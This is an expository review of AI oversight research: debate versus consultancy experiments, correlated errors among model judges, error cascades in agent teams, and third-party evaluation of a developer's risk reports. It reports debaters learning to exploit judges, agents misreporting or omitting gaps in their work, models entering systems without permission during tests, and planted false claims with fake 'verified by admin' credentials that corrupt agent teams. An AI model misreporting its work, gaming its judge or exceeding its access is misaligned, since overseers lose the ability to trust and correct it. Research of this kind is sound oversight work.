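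Judges can also check carefully but check the wrong thing. On the logic puzzles, at least 89 percent of the wrong approvals came from judges that accepted the stronger model's rule and then confirmed that its answer followed the rule. The reviewing model in the refund case made the same mistake. In a consultancy about one puzzle, the consultant said that each quarter of the solution was a copy of the input, sometimes flipped. The judge confirmed this row by row, but 165 squares were wrong. The rule failed on one of the puzzle's own examples, which the judge hadn't tried. After a debate about the same puzzle, the judge tested one of the critic's objections against all five examples and rejected the answer.

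Telling a judge to verify doesn't always help. The original instructions told judges to trace the program themselves and to find an input that made it fail before calling it wrong. Some judges responded by inventing faults in correct programs, even when the critic had rightly agreed with the answer. Removing these instructions raised the score of the first pair's judge by about 8 points in consultancy. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge then produced more verdicts the software couldn't read.

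The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Both conditions held on three pairs and both failed on two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. On the successful pairs, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, and a judge that copied the critic would have scored about the same. In the Opus pair, the critic had endorsed 24 of the 47 wrong answers, compared with the judge's 22. A judge that blindly followed this critic would have done almost as well, but its approval would not have been a separate check. To find out whether verification improves the score, researchers would need to pair a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check.

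General ability might also explain the pattern, since there were only five pairs and the three successful ones were the most capable. The verification rates cover only correct verdicts, and Claude Opus assigned all the labels without a human check. A consistent labelling bias could shift every rate, but it would not easily produce a drop as large as the gpt-oss judge's.

Critics also raised false objections, mostly about code. They rejected correct programs in 3 to 11 percent of all coding cases, often after tracing the code incorrectly. On the logic puzzles, the figure was below 2 percent. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false trace is easier to make plausible to a judge that isn't running the program.

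The answer key can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same group, using different programming tasks, judges approved 90 percent of supposedly wrong answers after debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. Their automated evaluation of the 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 57 percent. Some of the judges' apparent errors were therefore correct verdicts on working programs.

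### People with mistaken beliefs

Judges can test claims about programs and puzzles, but Carro and colleagues studied claims that most people can't test for themselves. The claims covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers collected 507 decisions from people under five arrangements. Each participant chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. In each arrangement, about half the participants began with a mistaken general view of the subject.

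Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 after, but made participants more confident. Credibility laundering has the same effect on listeners, who believe claims more strongly without judging them more accurately.

These figures are weaker evidence for debate than they seem. An accuracy of 57.6 percent is only a little better than a coin toss. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, that group had only about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

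The other groups also improved, though neither increase was statistically significant by itself. Participants who read a debate before discussing it with other people improved from 52.0 to 63.0 percent, and those who read one before a discussion with two AI models improved from 50.5 to 54.3 percent. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate beat consultancy for both people and models, with human judges reaching about 70 percent.

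Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy (62.2 percent, compared with 63.0 before the discussion). Combining people's separate votes worked better. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Confidence after a debate was a useful signal, since people who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time. Confidence before a debate may be a much weaker signal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which used different questions, 45 percent of the initial answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

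### Model judges, alone and in panels

Carro and colleagues gave the same claims to model judges, with mixed results. After debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, possibly by chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, probably not by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell after consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

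The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so arguments for the true statement could improve their accuracy only a little, while arguments for the false one could reduce it a good deal. By contrast, the model judges in the story experiments by Khan and colleagues started at chance accuracy and had no prior information about the answer. This difference may explain why debate helped those judges so much more. It also suggests that skilled arguments on both sides can make a judge less accurate when it already has good evidence of its own.

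The researchers also instructed some models to hold a mistaken view. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1 percent of the time before debate and 8.1 percent after, so debate seemed to entrench the error. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. They told each model to answer from its assigned viewpoint, but also to abandon that viewpoint if given strong enough reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may simply have been following the first instruction.

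Putting judges on panels created pressure to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that disagreed with the other two changed its answer during discussion 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the lone judge gave way 53.8 percent of the time. Requiring consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

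Being right didn't protect a judge in the minority.

| Panel | Minority judges who were right and gave way | Minority judges who were wrong and gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical judges, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones. The reverse was true in mixed panels, although only the seven-judge comparison is large enough to rule out chance. Discussion improved the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The judges in mixed panels differed in their model and in the personas the researchers gave them, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

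### Letting the experts agree

A debater has to keep defending its answer even if the other side convinces it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that rule. They took 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the cooperative version, the two models look for the specific point behind their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gives the final verdict.

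Weak judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after cooperation and 49.2 percent after debate. Cooperation did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of models and question sets. Debate also did worse than showing judges each expert's separate arguments, which gave 57.0 percent. Arguing back and forth seems to have made the judges' task harder.

But the judges contributed very little to the cooperative result. The experts agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and when GPT-4o mini was the judge, it accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always choosing the stronger expert's original answer would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly more than the whole procedure, although a judge might not know which expert was stronger.

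When the experts settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost always accepted it. This happened on roughly a third of the questions. A reader would then see two experts and a judge agree, even though one expert had started with the right answer and been talked out of it. Debate at least leaves the disagreement visible in the transcript.

More capable judges did about 3 to 4 points better with debate than with cooperation. Jiang and colleagues think such judges can extract useful information from the conflict itself. They assume that the experts are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that a dishonest expert would undermine both debate and cooperation. Cooperation is therefore a reasonable way to combine the views of honest experts, but this experiment gives no reason to trust it against a model that invents evidence.

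### Debaters that learn what the judge rewards

All the experiments above used models without further training, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Such training could make models more honest or teach them the judge's weaknesses.

Khan and colleagues came close to testing this by selecting arguments for persuasiveness without further training. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the selection helped the side with the right answer more. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate. The effect of selecting for approval therefore depended on whether an opponent was there to object.

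Training models to debate has had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and others (2026) found the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on another model's ratings. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Wells and others (2026) used a weaker model as the judge and improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A debater may learn better mathematics and better ways to exploit the judge at the same time, and a rising win rate can't show how much of each it has learned, so researchers have to compare the verdicts with known answers.

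This kind of training relies on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people were significantly more persuasive when they argued for true claims than for false ones, but AI models were not. The paper suggests that the advantage of truth may shrink as models become more persuasive. An opponent may restore some of that advantage, as happened in the story debates, where the opponent had the text and a tool that could prove a quotation was real.

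## Why agreement among several checkers can mislead

In a debate, the judge hears from an opponent who wants to disagree. Overseers more often rely on agreement, where several people or models look at a claim and nobody objects. How strongly this agreement supports the claim depends on where each of them got the evidence.

Suppose two engineers, A and B, want to know whether the refund method works. They could each test it on new conversations or each read the agent's four-page report.

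```
Two observers:              method --> A's own test --> A's verdict
                            method --> B's own test --> B's verdict

Two readers of one report:  method --> agent's report --> A's verdict

--> B's verdict
```

If A scores the conversations too generously, B's test will probably expose the mistake. But if the agent made up the report, both readers get the same false account. Hooper's rule for concurrent witnesses was meant for observers, and even observers can make the same mistake if they use the same scoring program.

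### Partly dependent checkers

Most checkers are neither fully independent nor exact copies of each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second checkers accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same claims.

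In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 claims were true, and a check passed 95 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. The table adds a second checker with the same pass rates and assumes that the two checkers' results are equally correlated for true and false claims.

| Correlation | True claims both approve | False claims both approve | Share that are true | Likelihood ratio of the second approval |
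|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 632 | 48 | 93% | 2.38 |
| 0.25 | 640 | 66 | 91% | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 648 | 84 | 89% | 1.39 |
| 1 | 665 | 120 | 85% | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker approves 70 percent of the false claims the first one approved. A reader who assumes the checkers are independent expects 48 false claims to get past both, but 84 do.

Dependence between checkers can matter even more when the checkers are good. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two checkers that accept 10 and 5 percent of false claims. If they err independently, 0.5 percent of false claims get past both. If the first checker also accepts every false claim the second accepts, 5 percent get past both, ten times as many.

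*Belief dependence* (2019) proposes a general test. If someone can predict with certainty that two thinkers, or twenty, will reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of them holding it alone. The bottom row of the table shows this case. Two good thermometers in the same bath will nearly always agree, so likely agreement isn't a bad sign in itself. The value of a second checker's agreement depends on how often it agrees when the first is wrong.

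### Experts with the same samples

In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had Adolf Hitler's private diaries, but a forger named Konrad Kujau had written them. Before publication, several handwriting experts had compared material from the find with samples attributed to Hitler and concluded that the same person wrote both, but the samples included other documents that Kujau had forged.

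A forged page matches forged samples about as well as a genuine page matches genuine ones, so the match was very weak evidence that Hitler had written anything. Another handwriting expert with the same samples would probably have reached the same conclusion. An expert who asked where each sample came from might have done better. Tests of the paper and bindings, which didn't depend on the samples, found materials that manufacturers introduced only after the war. The West German federal archive declared the diaries forgeries about two weeks after *Stern*'s announcement.

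### A claim that comes back to its author

Sometimes the shared source is the person seeking confirmation. *Epistemic Internalism and Testimonial Justification* (Egeland) quotes a case discussed in Wright's *Circular testimony* (2016). Agatha sees that Jesus College, across the street, is on fire. She phones Francesca, who tells Anna. Anna doesn't know the college, so Francesca describes the building and its location. Anna texts the description to Stacy, who recognises the college and phones Agatha to tell her it is on fire. Each of them believes the news without hesitation.

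Wright thinks the call does not make Agatha's belief any better justified. He compares her to Charlie, who measures a liquid's temperature with two instruments. Both read 19 °C, but one only copies the other's reading.

Egeland disagrees. He accepts that the call makes Agatha's belief no more reliable and brings her no closer to knowledge. But from her own point of view, she now has another reason to believe there is a fire, and he counts that as justification. I think he is right about how reasonable Agatha is, but that this is irrelevant to anyone deciding whether to send a fire engine, because Stacy would have made the same call if Agatha had mistaken a sunset for a fire.

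An AI agent can seem to corroborate its own claims. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how agents store early errors in memory as assumptions and later encounter them as apparent corroboration. The summary "two sources agree" hides this circularity, which a record of who first made the claim would expose.

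### Following earlier verdicts

Checkers who start with separate evidence can still lose their independence by letting one another's verdicts influence their own. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modelled this in 1992 and called the result an informational cascade.

Suppose reviewers decide one after another whether to approve a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Each makes a private check that is right 70 percent of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the checks behind them. The first reviewer follows her own check. The second reviewer repeats her verdict if his own check agrees with it. If his check disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so he tosses a coin.

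Suppose the first two reviewers approve, and the third reviewer's check comes out negative. She knows that the first check was positive and that the second probably was too. Together, those results outweigh her own, so she approves. She would also have approved after a positive check, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from her verdict and is in the same position she was. The fourth reviewer and everyone after therefore approve, whatever their own checks show.

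If the claim is true, the first two reviewers both approve with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. If it is false, the probability is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. A hundred consecutive approvals therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.595 / 0.195, or about 3.05. One private check has a ratio of 2.33 and two independent checks have a ratio of 5.44, so the hundred approvals are weaker evidence than two independent checks. About a quarter of such lines of reviewers eventually settle on the wrong verdict, although the hundred private checks combined would almost always give the right one.

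Unlike the manager in the refund case, every reviewer here does a real check and reasons correctly. The evidence is lost because they publish their verdicts without their findings. A cascade is also easy to break. If the fiftieth reviewer announces that her check was negative, the ratio drops to about 1.3, and the next reviewer can again act on a negative check.

Someone who understands this can start a cascade on purpose. In an example from Li and colleagues, a seller's agents bid and comment in an online auction until a real buyer concludes that the item must be valuable.

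### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models can make the same mistakes without sharing documents or seeing one another's verdicts, perhaps because they learned from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

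More accurate models shared more of their errors, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Similar training may not fully explain the trend. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and two models that correctly answer a wrongly keyed question will appear to share an error. This would distort the results most for the best models, which make few real errors.

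A judging model tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions they scored 41 and 51 percent respectively. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, although this correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the favouritism.

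Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

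Some of these items were ambiguous, so a verdict marked "wrong" may only be unpopular. But the panel was also worth about two votes on a different task with fixed answers. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth roughly twice as many votes as panels of models, though that comparison favours people because their labels came from the same pool as the answer key.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4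 to 8.9 percent. Choosing a second model for its accuracy may help more than choosing it for how much it differs from the first.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models in a pool failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with the 2.3 percent predicted from pairwise correlations. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and models that all fail may still give different wrong answers, which would alert a reader. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model failed, probably because at least one model guessed correctly on each. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on 12.7 percent.

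### One error in a team of agents

Agents that work together can share evidence, follow one another's conclusions and have the same blind spots. *From Spark to Fire* tested six popular frameworks for connecting agents by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data migration in the first agent's instructions and counting how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even in some teams with a reviewer.

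How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent distributes the work, an error planted in that agent spread to the whole team. An error planted in an ordinary worker led to infection rates of only 10 and 16 percent.

Their mathematical model of the spread assumes that each colleague who relies on the error has a separate chance of persuading an agent. In teams where all the agents talk to one another, that chance is an estimated 37 percent per round. Three such colleagues would persuade an agent 75 percent of the time in a round (1 − 0.63³), although all three are repeating one notice. The model fits the observed spread well, so repetition seems to have affected these agents much as independent confirmation should. But the fit doesn't establish why the agents accepted the error.

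False credentials were even more effective. A bare false claim inserted by the researchers rarely corrupted the team's final result. When they added a phrase such as "verified by admin" or "per company policy", which implied a check that nobody had made, the claim corrupted the result in at least 85 percent of runs on every type of task in five of the six frameworks.

To address this, the researchers placed a program between the agents. It splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictions back for rewriting. The lightest setting forwards uncertain claims with a warning label, and the strictest checks them all against a knowledge base.

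Averaged over three frameworks, the lightest setting kept the error out of the final result in 89 percent of runs and the strictest in 94 percent, compared with 32 percent when agents reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting processed nearly three times as much text per successful run as the lightest. In the worst case, the lightest setting succeeded in 58 percent of runs. Finding errors without blocking them barely helped, succeeding in 3 percent of runs compared with 2 percent with no defence. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, and the program would probably do worse where the relevant facts were missing.

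### What a dependent checker can still add

Checkers who rely on the same source can still add evidence, because each might have noticed an error. In a second version of Wright's case, Francesca, Anna and Stacy each consider whether the news could be false before passing it on. Wright allows that Stacy's call may now strengthen Agatha's belief, since an implausible story might never have returned to her. Agreement within Kohli's panel was also informative. The majority verdict was right on 91 percent of the items where the panel was unanimous and 63 percent of the others, although this is partly because the panel tended to agree on easier items.

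Checkers who all read the same report can catch only the errors visible in it, however many there are. To catch the rest, someone has to read the experiment's log.

Checkers that tend to miss different false claims can even do better than independent ones. If two checkers each pass 40 percent of false claims, but never the same ones, no false claim gets past both. *Stern* would therefore have gained more from a paper chemist than from another handwriting expert, even if the chemist made more mistakes overall.

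## Who vouches for whom in the oversight of AI systems today

By late 2026, several parties vouched for a leading AI model before the public had to rely on it. Agents reported on their own work, models judged research, the developer assessed the risks, and an outside evaluator reviewed that assessment. The US government was counting on auditors to add another opinion. These parties differ more than a panel of similar models would, but their approvals support each other only to the extent that each party could examine evidence for itself. The evidence for this account comes from separate cases, not from one claim traced through every level, and at the upper levels it mostly concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

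### Agents that report on their own work

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, compared claims of finished work with the code on AITRAP, an online platform where 19 AI agents work on problems. A coordinating account tells all the agents when it has fixed a fault in the platform. It made 179 announcements between August 31 and October 12, and Lei and Lei found ten separate claims in them that a named file had been changed. The promised code was in the named file in six cases, and the check failed in the other four.

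Lei and Lei call the four claims unverifiable, which readers could mistake for false. For two of them, the code was in a different file, and for a third it was in a file with the right name but in a directory the check didn't cover. The fourth failure may be the checkers' own mistake, because the code does seem to be in the named file and Lei and Lei can't reproduce their verdict. The paper's summary suggests that some of the fixes might not exist, but all four left some trace, and the audit found no clear case of invented work. The audit also didn't run any code, so even the six successes show only that the expected text was present in the expected location.

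Three of the files hadn't changed since the announcement, which Lei and Lei treat as evidence against the claims. But the files would also be unchanged if someone had fixed the faults before the announcement.

Ten claims from one platform are weak evidence about agents elsewhere. If they were a random sample, the true failure rate could be from 12 to 74 percent. Lei and Lei also run the coordinating account and checked the claims themselves. They write that a person operates the account, so some of the announcements may not be an AI agent's work. They warn that an agent that reads about a new safeguard may drop its own precautions, but they don't report a case of this.

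Agents can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose an agent can't open one of the files it needs, finishes the task without it and doesn't mention the gap. This is harder to catch than a false statement because the reader has nothing to look up. A developer who had removed the file as a test would notice the omission, but someone who assigns an agent ordinary work usually doesn't know what went wrong, as with the crash in the refund case.

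### Models that judge research

Reviewers have to use judgment to decide whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, because they can't check this the way they can check whether a file contains a piece of code. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models' judgment of AI safety proposals matches that of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, a researcher was strongly confident about both scores and put one proposal at least two points above the other.

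Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, picked the same proposal as the researcher 60 percent of the time. The other models' results could be explained by guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the researcher's labels 77 percent of the time. For a choice between two proposals, these figures imply a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the best model's verdict and about 3.3 for a second researcher's. Part of Fable 5's lead may also be luck, since so many models were tested on so few pairs. But it was the only model that did better with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. In the comparisons, its agreement with the researcher rose from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum effort.

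Some of the models' errors resemble those of the reviewing model in the refund case. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

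The researchers' labels are also opinions, since nobody has carried out the projects to see which succeed. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the best model had also reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. The test may therefore understate what the researchers or the model could do with more effort.

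Baig and colleagues think a model with better judgment could stand in for researchers' feedback. They don't show that any laboratory already lets a model decide which projects go ahead, so laundering at this level is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

Models already play a part in assessing safety, however. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude models and includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Any fault Claude points out may be valuable, because staff can look into it. Its approval is worth much less, because a model with hidden bad aims would have at least as much reason to approve as a well-behaved one.

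Anthropic has also relied on an agent to decide which records needed attention. On July 30 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an agent had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, who had not yet read them, and discovered a fourth incident. The July count was therefore less complete than the size of the search suggested.

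### METR and the evidence readers can't see

That evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. It has also reviewed two parts of the August risk report. One covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and argues that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion as a best guess, but thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Someone who hears only that METR agreed could easily credit Anthropic's whole argument. They could also miss that the conclusion may not hold as models improve, since it rests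 mainly on the models' limited capabilities.

METR had reacted similarly to an earlier risk report, from February. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on its own tests of the model. Because the evidence from those tests didn't come through the developer, METR's agreement added support for the conclusion.

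The October review is harder to classify. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned something from the review that they couldn't have learned from Anthropic's own publication, so in that respect it was a real check. But the reviewers still relied on Anthropic's account of its own work, so they would have had little chance of noticing if one of the reported experiments had never taken place. There is no sign that this happened.

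Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. The veto still makes a favourable review somewhat weaker evidence, since readers would never see an unfavourable one that the company had blocked. The open criticism in this review suggests that Anthropic wasn't using its veto that way.

METR had much better access for its next two publications, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power,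 staffing and AI use.

| METR's publication | What METR saw | What Anthropic could remove | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review; it removed nothing | Risk was low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| Automated research review, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Non-public information | Risk was low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |
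| Assessment of AI progress, November | Internal data and interviews | Non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before |

METR had both versions of the risk report and could compare them. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but it left out the uncertainty in the private version, much as warnings are sometimes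 lost when one AI agent hands work to another. This is the closest to a documented case of laundering in the chain, though a mild one.

Anthropic then redacted some of METR's evidence before publication, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a second reason for withholding safety evidence in general, which is that malicious people could use some of it. Both reasons are sensible, but withholding evidence leaves the public relying on METR's word about data that METR could see for itself. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the hidden evidence, but unlike those who relied on the manager's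 signature in the refund case, they know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

How far to trust METR is in dispute. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but received free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't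 remove those supervisors.

These ties could make METR lenient about evidence that nobody else can see, and its published criticisms can't rule that out. But the flat no still goes too far, because a reviewer with no power to stop anything can correct what people believe. METR told readers that the monitoring looked weaker than they had reason to think, and that the speedup was closer to two than the public wording suggested.

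### Auditors and the companies that hire them

The US government now wants outside auditors at all the companies that signed its September accord on AI, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* as a set of voluntary commitments. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. There is no deadline for completing the external audits.

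AI companies hire their own auditors, and that choice matters even before any payment is made. Suppose five firms could do the audit, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a particular fault. The chance that at least one would overlook it is 67 percent, and the company would have a reason to prefer that firm if it could guess which one it was.

The deadlines don't settle who pays the evaluators. Anthropic did not pay METR for its help, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on one client's fees, but it also earns money by helping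 businesses and governments deploy AI, and they will buy more of that help if they trust the models.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. The White House timetable has a related problem, since companies will hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due.

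Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with settled rules. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Even an independent auditor with full access would therefore struggle to certify that a model is safe, but could still confirm narrower facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it lists and what the results were. An official who read that confirmation as a finding that the model was safe would be making the manager's mistake in the refund case. In early December, with the hiring deadline still weeks away, there was no record of any official making that mistake.

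## Checks that stop a fabrication and what they cost

An auditor who can't certify that a model is safe can still find out whether the company ran a particular test, most reliably by running it again. Editors can similarly phone the person quoted or open the document cited. These checks work because they bypass whoever made the claim, but people skip them because they take time and usually confirm what everyone already believed.

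### Going back to the source

Phoning the person quoted exposes an invented speaker or remark, provided the editor finds the number without the writer's help. The German Times reports that Relotius answered evidence against him with further forgeries, so proof that came through him was unreliable. A phone call doesn't help when the source invented the story, as Jackie's long call with *Rolling Stone*'s checker showed. Opening a cited document exposes an invented quotation or court case, but not a false statement in a real document.

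Both checks are becoming less reliable. In *Holding the Line*, a Princeton report based on a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) warn that AI can cheaply produce a convincing copy of an organisation's website, with fabricated records to match. A reporter also can't be sure who is speaking on a video call. A checker may have to establish several other facts before confirming the one in question.

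Even a small rerun of a test can expose invented results. Suppose the manager in the refund case had someone try the new method on 50 conversations instead of 500, and accepted the agent's claim if at most two contained a made-up rule. A method that worked as reported would pass about 68 percent of the time, and one that changed nothing would pass about 5 percent. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 13, roughly what three independent checks gave in the earlier example. But this rerun would also reject a working method about a third of the time, so a failure should lead to a larger test before anyone makes an accusation.

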